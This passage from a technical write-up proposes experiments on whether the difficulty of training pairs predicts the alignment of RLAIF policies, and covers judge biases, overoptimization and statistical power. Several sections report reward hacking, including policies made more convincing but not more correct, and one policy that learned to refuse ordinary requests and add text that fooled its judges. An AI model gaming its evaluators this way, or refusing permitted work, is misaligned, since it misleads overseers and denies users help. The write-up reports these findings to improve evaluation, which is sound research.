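The order of training could work in a similar way. Easy-to-hard training in Curriculum-RLAIF ends on random pairs, which may leave the reward model better at separating the policy's usual responses. Lin and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could retrain the reward models with ordered, shuffled and reversed stages, then compare their variance and harm-aware accuracy. Measuring variance would take only about 5,000 scored responses per reward model and no reinforcement learning. If neither measure differed among the three orders, the 7-point advantage of easy-to-hard training over shuffled stages would need another explanation.

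## How to measure the alignment of the trained policy

To find out whether the difficulty of training pairs predicts alignment, researchers need to measure the policy's alignment without using the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, which support different conclusions.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
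|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate against the starting policy | The judge usually prefers the new responses | The size of the improvement, rare failures, and standards the judge doesn't apply |
| Gold reward | How a trusted score changes throughout training | Errors in the gold scorer |
| Human preference | People usually prefer the new responses | Faults that people can't see or check |
| Behavioural tests | How often a particular failure happens | Failures that nobody tests for |

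Human preference is usually the most relevant of these measures for an assistant, but it is slow to collect and noisy. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had researchers compare 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them. They kept the labels of two annotators, who agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate can hide rare but serious failures. For example, a trained policy could win 95% of comparisons with the starting policy by being slightly more polite, even if on the other 5% of prompts it gives dangerous instructions that the starting policy refused to give.

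A policy can have a high harmlessness win rate without being helpful on ordinary requests, or a high helpfulness win rate while also helping with dangerous ones. Neither win rate directly measures honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Comparisons of single responses also leave out long conversations and tasks in which the policy uses software tools.

A harmfulness test should report both how often the policy helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Detecting rare failures requires a large test. If a policy gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million similar requests.

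A simple way to test for sycophancy is to ask the policy the same factual question several times, vary the opinion the user expresses, and count how often the answer changes to match that opinion. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes a sycophancy task among its tests of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the developers wanted.

Reward hacking is easiest to measure on tasks with known answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained policies to win a judge's approval, then measured how often the original judge accepted their wrong answers. After one round, the rate rose from 65% to 89% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, raised accuracy by about 3 percentage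 points and did not inflate the judge's approval.

A control run that bases the reward on the correct answer helps identify the cause of a failure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters became 5.4 points more accurate with this reward, but did not improve when the reward came from a judge. The judge accepted one solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A smaller policy made no detectable gain with either reward, so its lack of progress was not evidence against the judge.

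### Length and position bias

AI judges tend to favour longer responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons, although the average difference in length was only 13 to 14 words. When the summaries had to fit a fixed length budget, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been for useful content in the extra words. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, gives clearer evidence of bias. When human annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

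Length limits work well for summaries, but they would change what a general assistant writes, so researchers can instead correct an assistant's win rate statistically for response length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on AlpacaEval 2 of 5.2 to 8.0 points in raw win rate, but 2.9 to 6.1 points after length correction. Because the correction can also remove credit for useful detail, it is best to report the raw and corrected win rates along with the average response length.

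Position bias can be even larger. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, their judges changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. Averaging the verdicts from both orders turns each reversed pair into a tie, which cancels the position effect but also discards any real preference between those two responses. With 55.4% ties, no policy could have a win rate above 72.3%. Win rates from a single order are therefore not comparable with those averaged over both orders.

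Better judging instructions can reduce reversals. In the summary experiment, judges disagreed with themselves 44% to 65% less often when they could declare a tie and had to reflect on each criterion before deciding. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so the direction of the bias depended on the layout, and a fixed correction for "first" or "second" position would not have worked.

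### Bias shared with the labelling model

If the model that labelled the training pairs also evaluates the policy, the policy may be rewarded for matching that model's preferences in both training and evaluation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on data from two language models, then had both language models judge the students. Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average.

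The score was 23.6% when the judges had written the students' training text, but only 5.2% when they had labelled preference pairs for DPO, which is closer to RLAIF. If the two judges' average was 50%, a score of 5.2% means the related judge gave its own student 52.6%. This estimate comes from one student model and one pair of judges, so it is only a rough guide.

If a judge shares biases with the labelling model, using it to evaluate every policy does not necessarily cancel them out. Curriculum-RLAIF uses fewer AI labels than conventional RLAIF, so such a judge would probably make the curriculum look worse than it is.

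Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution. Awuni and colleagues found that, after accounting for differences in quality, judges from all four families they tested favoured their own family's responses by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A panel from several families can reduce the effect of these preferences, but the results depend on which judges are included. Replacing a balanced panel with other combinations changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Developers can also calibrate a judge on held-out examples, which reduced one measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3 in experiments by Li, Sun and colleagues.

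These precautions don't fully protect against a policy that has learned to persuade judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training also raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that judges from other model families accepted, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge.

### The sampling error of win rates

Even an unbiased judge gives an imprecise win rate when it sees a limited number of prompts. For a true win rate $w$ and $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is

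$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

With $w=0.9$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard error is 0.0095. The difference between two such policies has a standard error of $\sqrt2\times0.0095=0.0134$, which gives a 95% margin of error of $1.96\times0.0134\approx0.026$. A smaller difference, such as 0.90 against 0.92, could therefore be due to chance.

This test would detect a true difference of 0.026 only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.038 for an 80% chance of detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would take about 6,900 comparisons per policy.

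Researchers can reduce the error by testing both policies on the same prompts and analysing the results in pairs. If both policies had a win rate of 0.9 and their verdicts were independent, the verdicts would differ on 18% of prompts. If they differ on only 10%, the threshold falls from 0.026 to about 0.020. Researchers can also average preference probabilities instead of counting wins, as *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does over 1,000 held-out prompts.

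More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose the true win rate varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one run per method and 1,000 comparisons per run, the threshold is 0.061. Unlimited prompts would lower it only to 0.055, while five runs per method would lower it to 0.027. An experiment that compares training sets should therefore use part of its budget for repeated runs.

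### How overoptimization changes the result

The choice of checkpoint can matter more than sampling error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the smaller models with PPO and best-of-n. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

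With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fit the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ by method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast overoptimization reduces it. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain falls to zero at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. This formula probably doesn't hold very close to the starting policy.

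In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later trained reward models on data with 25% wrong labels. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which substantially reduced the policy's final performance.

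The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and similar methods can also overoptimize, sometimes before one full pass through the data. It adds that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less.

In some runs the gold reward becomes unreliable. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its ratings. When policies were trained against smaller judges that scored responses without reasoning first, the gold judge eventually gave every policy lower scores. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

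When the smaller judges reasoned first, the gold scores kept rising, especially after 700 to 1,000 steps. But one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led judges to treat the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 responses the researchers read. GPT-4.1, a different judge on a different benchmark, gave the policy a win rate of 89.6% for creative writing. Reading a sample of responses revealed the failure, which the gold judge and GPT-4.1 had both missed.

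### Choosing checkpoints for a comparison

Two reward models can change places depending on when the comparison is made. Suppose reward model A has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, while B has $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=0.5$. Suppose also that the distance $d$ grows by 2 every 100 steps with A and by 4 with B. The reinforcement learning formula then gives these gold rewards:

| Point of comparison | Policy trained with A | Policy trained with B |
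|---|---|---|
| After 100 steps | 1.58 | 2.03 |
| After 300 steps | 2.77 | −0.51 |
| At a KL divergence of 4 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| At a KL divergence of 36 | 2.77 | 1.82 |
| At each policy's best checkpoint | 3.09 | 2.03 |

B is better for a short run and A for a long one. When they are compared at equal KL divergence, the ranking changes at about 7.4. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reward models of different sizes had nearly the same $\alpha$ in reinforcement learning, so beyond $d=1$ the one with the smaller $\beta$ stayed ahead. Reward models trained on easy and hard pairs could differ in both constants, so their curves could cross.

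In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model valued features such as headings and lists, then tracked the gap between its score and the gold reward. A forecast made before training ranked the effects of these edits almost correctly over the first 30 steps, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed. Real upgrades to the reward model kept their order, so short runs aren't always misleading. But training sets that differ only in difficulty may produce small changes more like the edits, so a 30-step trial could rank them wrongly.

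Comparing policies after the same number of training steps shows what developers would get from a fixed training recipe. Comparing them at the same KL divergence from the reference policy helps separate the quality of the reward model from how fast its scores move the policy. For the second comparison, researchers can vary the KL penalty and plot policy quality against KL divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted the reward model's score this way for two algorithms and found that most of the differences appeared to be noise.

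Policies with the same KL divergence can differ in their risk of overoptimization. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized severely, while 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached similar KL values without immediate collapse. KL comparisons work best between policies trained from the same starting policy with the same algorithm.

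The best checkpoint for each reward model shows what that model could achieve if developers knew when to stop training. Evaluators should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its win rate on another. If they used the same 1,000 prompts for both, picking the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints that each had a true win rate of 0.9 would overstate the win rate by about 1.5 points, assuming the checkpoints' errors were independent.

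*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* offers a practical way to choose which checkpoints to evaluate. In each of three training runs per task, it selects a new checkpoint whenever the reward has risen by at least 0.05 since the last selection, and always includes the one with the highest reward. Adding checkpoints at regular intervals would help catch a decline after the reward levels off.

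### When best-of-n can replace reinforcement learning

Comparing many reward models takes much less compute with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning, because the reward models can all score the same responses. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) notes that, under some assumptions, best-of-n approaches the ideal policy for KL-penalised reinforcement learning. It can be a reasonable substitute when the policy will stay close to its starting point and the main concern is how well the reward model ranks that policy's responses.

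Its distance from the starting policy is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is only 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Reaching 36, as in the example above, would take about $10^{16}$ responses per prompt. Best-of-n therefore can't show what happens when reinforcement learning makes very rare responses common.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. This prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but in PPO it only reduced overoptimization unless they also added a small KL penalty. A developer who had tested only best-of-n might have concluded that the penalty was unnecessary.

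Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so it could also miss the effect of training order entirely if order mainly changed the reward variance.

Testing only one value of $n$ can also miss overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Testing several values of $n$ takes little extra compute, because smaller groups can reuse responses from the largest one.

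*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) tests its new judge with best-of-n selection. Using this judge to pick the best of eight responses raised the creative-writing win rate by 7.6 points over using a judge trained with reinforcement learning. The paper presents this only as evidence that the new judge selects better responses, and says that training separate policies would be a stronger test.

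Researchers studying pair difficulty need that stronger test because some benefits of hard pairs may appear only later in training, once the policy writes better responses. Best-of-n would not detect those benefits, so it could make hard pairs look less useful than they are.

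## How to test whether difficulty predicts alignment

A direct test would vary only the difficulty of each reward model's training pairs, then train a policy with each model. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest data come from Curriculum-RLAIF, which reports both reward-model accuracy and policy win rates for four training methods.

### What the Curriculum-RLAIF figures show

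Lin and colleagues give accuracies for 24 reward models, one for each combination of four methods, two base models (Gemma-1-2B and LLaMA-3-8B) and three tasks. Each reward model has a matching win rate. The averages below use the win rates from the 2026 revision.

| Method | Training pairs | Average accuracy | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* labels | Random (hard) | 61.5% | 81.3% |
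| RLCD | Contrastive (easy) | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Conventional RLAIF | Random (hard) | 71.3% | 85.3% |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | Graded, easy to hard | 77.7% | 92.2% |

Across all 24 reward models, accuracy and win rate correlate at only 0.45, because summarization has the highest accuracies and the lowest win rates. Subtracting the average for each combination of model and task removes such differences and raises the correlation to 0.85. Each extra point of accuracy then goes with about 0.59 points of win rate.

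The curriculum accounts for much of this relationship. Without it, the correlation is 0.75, and each extra point of accuracy goes with an increase of only 0.29 points in win rate. A line fitted to the other three methods also underestimates the curriculum's win rate in all six combinations, by 4 to 8 points. Random error in the accuracies would flatten the line, but it could explain the whole underestimate only if each accuracy came from a test set of about 90 pairs. The curriculum therefore seems to improve the policy by more than the reward model's accuracy would predict.

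That extra improvement may not come from difficulty, since the curriculum also uses a different training order and fewer AI labels. RLCD and conventional RLAIF are at opposite ends of the difficulty range. Their average accuracies differ by 1.3 points and their win rates by 1.8, which gives little sign that difficulty has a separate effect.

In three of the six combinations, the more accurate of these two reward models led to the worse policy:

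| Model and task | Accuracy: RLCD | Accuracy: conventional | Win rate: RLCD | Win rate: conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, helpfulness | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, summarization | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA, helpfulness | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Differences of 1 or 2 points in accuracy are too small to mean much, because with 500 test pairs the standard error of such a difference would be nearly 3 points. The 2025 win rates also give three reversals, but one of them is in a different combination.

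The 24 data points can show that accuracy is a useful guide when training methods differ widely. They are much weaker evidence about difficulty because they cover only four methods, each repeated six times. Two of those methods use pairs of the same difficulty but differ by 10 percentage points in accuracy because of how the judge labels the pairs.

Lin and colleagues report win rates for the shuffled and reversed stages but omit those orders from their accuracy table. Retraining 12 reward models (two orders, two base models and three tasks) would supply the missing accuracies without any reinforcement learning. If reward models trained on shuffled stages were as accurate as those trained on ordered stages, accuracy could not explain the 7-point advantage of easy-to-hard training.

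### Keep the responses and change the pairing

A full experiment has to separate difficulty from everything that usually changes with it. The simplest way is to put the same responses in every training set and pair them differently:

1. The starting policy answers each of 4,000 prompts until it has 16 responses of similar length.
2. A gold reward model ranks the 16 responses from best to worst.
3. For an easy prompt, the experimenter pairs responses eight ranks apart: 1 with 9, 2 with 10, and so on up to 8 with 16.
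4. For an intermediate prompt, the pairs are four ranks apart: 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7, 4 with 8, and the same again for ranks 9 to 16.
5. For a hard prompt, the pairs are neighbours: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on.

Each pairing uses every response exactly once and produces eight pairs per prompt, or 32,000 in total, so the prompts, the model that wrote the responses, the average quality and the average length are the same across pairings. If quality follows a normal distribution, the average quality gap within a pair is 1.52 standard deviations for easy pairs, 0.88 for intermediate ones and 0.26 for hard ones.

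Pairing responses of similar length matters even though the average lengths match. If better responses tended to be longer, the length difference within a pair would be greatest in the easy set, and the reward model could learn to reward length.

Training sets can then differ in composition. A mostly easy set might use the easy pairing for 60% of prompts and each of the others for 20%. A mostly hard set would instead use the hard pairing for 60%, and a balanced set would use each pairing for a third of prompts. Every set contains all three kinds of pair, so the experimenter can also vary the order within each set.

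The experimenter should fix this measure of difficulty before training, because the choice can change the result. In the revised Curriculum-RLAIF results, sorting random pairs by the reward distance of the model in training beat conventional RLAIF in all nine combinations of model and task, while sorting them by an external reward model's distance did so in only five. A researcher who tried both and reported only the better one would overstate the effect of training order.

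### Why random label flips don't imitate an AI judge

Label noise needs its own experimental conditions. Researchers usually simulate it by flipping a fixed share of labels at random, as Wen and colleagues did to make their ten reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real preference noise typically depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

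The effect of label errors depends heavily on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF with two base models, using five random seeds for one and three for the other. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins almost eliminated the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, flipping the small-margin pairs reversed 40% of preferences, compared with 23% for the large-margin pairs.

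However, flipping every close pair is harsher than anything a confused judge would do, since even guessing gets half of the labels right. The margin-dependent noise in Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, has the same limitation. With $\Delta$ as the gap between the scores, the probability of a flip is

$$N=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\Delta|<t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

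where the threshold $t$ sets the total share of flips. A more realistic version makes errors gradually less likely as the gap grows:

$$N=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{s}\right)$$

The judge is then wrong half the time on ties, and $s$ sets how quickly its accuracy improves as the gap between the two responses widens. With $s=0.6$ standard deviations, it would mislabel about 39% of hard pairs, 19% of intermediate ones and 7% of easy ones.

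AI judges also make errors in a consistent direction, which a reward model can learn. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had a reward accuracy of 63.3% on clean labels. Accuracy fell to 57.0% when 40% of labels were flipped at random, and to 51.7% when only 10% were flipped according to response length. A classification experiment in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) showed a smaller difference of the same kind. Mislabelling 3.5% of examples at random lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 1.3 points when the wrong label was always one easily confused with the right one.

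Reward models and AI judges may even share errors. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF in *SEAL*. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both times, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Some of the human labels are probably wrong, but random flips would not produce this pattern in either case. Adding more judges may not help much, because their errors can remain dependent even when each judge is accurate (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026).

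The experiment should therefore use three sets of labels for the same pairs:

- **Gold labels** follow the gold reward model's ranking, so they contain no noise by the experiment's own standard.
- **Judge labels** come from an AI judge, as in ordinary RLAIF.
- **Matched random labels** start from the gold labels and flip as many as the judge got wrong, but at random.

With the error rates above, the judge would mislabel about 16% of a mostly easy set and 29% of a mostly hard one, so the matched random sets would have the same rates. Comparing random with gold labels shows the effect of the number of errors. Comparing judge with random labels shows the combined effect of where the errors fall and their direction. If judge labels do worse, a follow-up with the gradual formula can separate those two causes, because its errors are concentrated on hard pairs but have no consistent direction.

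The experimenter should not clean the labels by removing close pairs, because this would change the data composition that the experiment is meant to test. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a method that averages the reward gap over eight reward models and treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as mislabelled. Removing those pairs would discard many correctly labelled hard pairs along with the errors. Treating close pairs as mislabelled can still improve a reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports a gain from flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength.

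### Training order and evaluation

Each combination of composition and labels needs three training orders: easy to hard, hard to easy, and individually shuffled pairs. Curriculum-RLAIF lacks the individually shuffled control. All three orders should use the same learning-rate schedule.

The experimenter then standardizes the rewards and trains one policy with each reward model. Within each base-model family, every policy starts from the same initial policy and uses the same PPO settings. The experimenter should compare the policies at equal KL divergence. The main outcome could be the win rate according to a judge from a different family than the labelling judge, with gold reward and a sample of human comparisons as checks.

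Testing general ability is also useful, because a harmlessness win rate does not measure it. In Curriculum-RLAIF, conventional training lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 68.2% to 66.8%, while the policy from the curriculum scored 68.3%.

### Does difficulty improve the predictions?

The analysis compares three predictions of the policy's alignment $A$:

$$\begin{aligned}
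\text{Base:}\quad & \hat A=a_{m,t}\\
\text{With accuracy:}\quad & \hat A=a_{m,t}+bQ\\
\text{With difficulty:}\quad & \hat A=a_{m,t}+bQ+cD+dO
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a_{m,t}$ is the average for base model $m$ and task $t$, $Q$ is reward-model accuracy, $D$ is the share of hard pairs and $O$ is the training order. Order has three values, so in practice it needs two coefficients. If difficulty helps predict alignment beyond what accuracy already predicts, the last formula should have smaller errors than the second.

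Adding variables to a formula always improves its fit to the data used to estimate its coefficients, so the formulas need to be compared on new data. The experimenter can estimate the coefficients on all but one model family, predict the alignment of the policies from the remaining family, and repeat this for each family. Averages from other families are little help in predicting a new family's results, so every family needs a reference run, such as one trained on a balanced, shuffled set with gold labels. The formulas then predict differences from that run.

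Even this check can succeed by luck. If difficulty were useless and had a 50% chance of improving the predictions for each family, it would improve them for all four one time in 16. A stronger check is to randomly reassign the difficulty values among the training sets 1,000 times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as the real one.

The test should also compare difficulty with reward-model accuracy measured separately on close and distant test pairs. Curriculum-RLAIF improved accuracy most on the summaries that human annotators had found hardest to compare. If that improvement is what helps the policy, difficulty would improve predictions based on average accuracy but not predictions based on the two separate accuracies. A developer could then measure those two accuracies directly and ignore the training data.

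### How errors in accuracy create false results

Difficulty can seem to predict alignment simply because accuracy is measured badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link. But when the analyst can control only for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, ice cream sales still seem to predict deaths, as they did in 92% of the simulations.

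Suppose difficulty affects the policy only by changing the reward model's true accuracy. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between difficulty and true accuracy, and let $\lambda$ be the reliability of measured accuracy, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. The share of difficulty's effect that wrongly remains after controlling for measured accuracy is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda\rho^2}$$

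The table assumes that $\rho$ is 0.5 and that true accuracies vary around 75% with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Test pairs | Reliability of accuracy | Share of the effect that wrongly remains |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 3% |

Training more reward models doesn't solve this problem. Westfall and Yarkoni show that false positives become more common as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes the remaining spurious association easier to detect. A larger test set helps, and so does a structural equation model, which estimates the measurement error as part of the analysis.

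Reward-model accuracy can also be measured precisely but on the wrong responses. If the test pairs come from other models, difficulty may seem to add information beyond accuracy only because it predicts how well the reward model ranks the policy's own responses, which those pairs don't measure. The test set should therefore contain new responses from the starting policy.

### When difficulty works through accuracy

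If difficulty improves a policy only by changing the reward model's accuracy, a developer who already knows that accuracy learns nothing more about the policy from the difficulty. Statisticians call this complete mediation. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* calls the effect that passes through the middle variable (here, the reward model's accuracy) the indirect effect and the rest the direct effect.

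Suppose that moving from a mostly easy to a mostly hard set raises accuracy by 4 points, and each point of accuracy raises the win rate by 0.6 points. The indirect effect is then 2.4 points. If the win rate rises by 2.4 points in total, there is no direct effect, and difficulty doesn't help predict the win rate once accuracy is known. If it rises by 4 points, the direct effect is 1.6 points.

The win rate might also stay the same, which would mean a direct effect of −2.4 points. Composition alone would then predict nothing, but it would still help a developer who knew the reward model's accuracy, because a reward model trained on hard pairs would lead to a worse policy than expected from its accuracy. Measuring only the total effect would not reveal this.

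Medical researchers face the same question when a drug trial uses a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as stroke. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 criterion, which requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the final outcome. If reward-model accuracy met this criterion, difficulty would add nothing to accuracy as a predictor of alignment, contrary to the claim that it does.

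Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in a surrogate that justifies expecting an improvement in the final outcome. Calculated from the 24 Curriculum-RLAIF data points, it is roughly 14 points of accuracy. Most pairs of methods in the table differ by less than that, although a larger experiment would probably lower the threshold.

Randomly assigning the difficulty of the training pairs is not enough to identify these effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that randomizing the treatment does not randomize the middle variable, so something else may affect both that variable and the outcome. For example, a lucky random seed could make a reward model both more accurate and better suited to the policy. Difficulty might also change how sharply the reward model separates responses, which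 could affect both its accuracy and the policy.

In the worst case, this leads to a surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values correlate with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that statistically adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as controlling it in an experiment.

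### Reward models matched on accuracy

A second experiment can control accuracy more directly. The experimenter trains several reward models on mostly easy pairs and several on mostly hard pairs, all with gold labels, and varies the number of pairs until the two groups have the same accuracy. The experimenter then trains a policy with each reward model. If alignment differs between the two groups of policies, the difficulty of the training data helps predict alignment in a way that reward-model accuracy alone does not.

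The reward models' accuracies have to match closely, and the match has to hold on new data. With 20,000 test pairs, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a match within half a point is realistic. When reward models are selected because their scores agree, some of that agreement is luck, so the experimenter should measure accuracy again on fresh pairs before training the policies.

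Matching the two groups on accuracy means they use different amounts of training data. To check whether this matters, the experimenter can train extra reward models on different numbers of equally difficult pairs and see whether those with similar accuracy lead to similar policies.

Label noise or differences in score scale could explain why Lin, Lu and colleagues got different policies from about equally accurate reward models. Using gold labels and standardized rewards would also rule out these explanations. If the policies still differed, the experimenter could check whether reward variance explains the difference.

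If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, about 20 policies per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Nine per group would be enough for a 3-point difference.

### How many reward models are enough?

Studies that relate reward models to policies usually have very few reward models. For a correlation $r$ based on $n$ independent reward models, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

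$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between accuracy and PPO results using ten reward models. If those ten are independent observations, the 95% confidence interval is −0.03 to 0.90. The 90 pairings of gold and tested reward models don't add independent evidence, because they reuse the same ten models. The same correlation across 30 independent reward models would give an interval of 0.32 to 0.80.

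The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $\rho$ is roughly

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)}\right)^2$$

| True correlation | Reward models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |

Each additional variable that the analysis controls for requires about one more reward model. The larger problem is that controlling for accuracy probably leaves only a small correlation between difficulty and alignment. Thirty reward models may be enough to show that difficulty predicts alignment, but showing that it improves on accuracy as a predictor could easily take 100 or 200.

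Testing the same policy on more prompts or repeating its evaluations doesn't add independent data points. Training with new random seeds helps average out variation between runs, but it can't show whether a result applies to other model families.

### A full version and a reduced version

The full experiment below has 27 training recipes for each model family and task. The reduced version keeps only the most informative conditions: mostly easy and mostly hard sets, gold and judge labels, and shuffled and easy-to-hard order.

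| | Full | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compositions × label sets × orders | 3 × 3 × 3 | 2 × 2 × 2 |
| Model families | 4 | 2 |
| Tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Random seeds | 3 | 2 |
| Reward models, each with its own policy | 648 | 32 |
| GPU-hours | 25,920 | 1,280 |
| GPU cost | $51,800 | $2,600 |
| Judging the policies | $19,400 | $1,000 |
| Labelling the pairs | up to $4,600 | up to $1,200 |
| Total | about $76,000 | about $4,700 |

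These estimates assume models of about 8 billion parameters and 40 GPU-hours per run, or ten hours on the four A100 processors that Lin and colleagues used. Training a reward model on 32,000 pairs should take 3 to 4 GPU-hours, and PPO on 50,000 responses should take about 9. The remaining hours allow for generating the responses, evaluation and inefficient use of the hardware. The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour and $0.003 per judgement, with 10,000 judgements per policy. The matched-accuracy experiment would add about 40 runs and $4,400.

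With 16 runs on each side of a comparison, the reduced version could detect a 2.2-point effect of composition, labels or order on the win rate. It could detect an interaction, such as hard pairs helping with gold labels but not with judge labels, only if the difference were at least about 4.4 points. Two families are too few to tell whether difficulty improves predictions for new models.

Either version would take much less compute with best-of-n in place of PPO. Wu used best-of-n to show that a reward model trained with half of its labels flipped did no better than random selection, even though the scores it assigned kept rising. But best-of-n is better suited to screening out poor reward models than to measuring the effects of difficulty.

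Running the reduced version first is sensible. If composition and order make no visible difference with either set of labels, the full version is hard to justify. If they do make a difference, the results will show which conditions to keep and how many seeds to run.

### Results that would refute each claim

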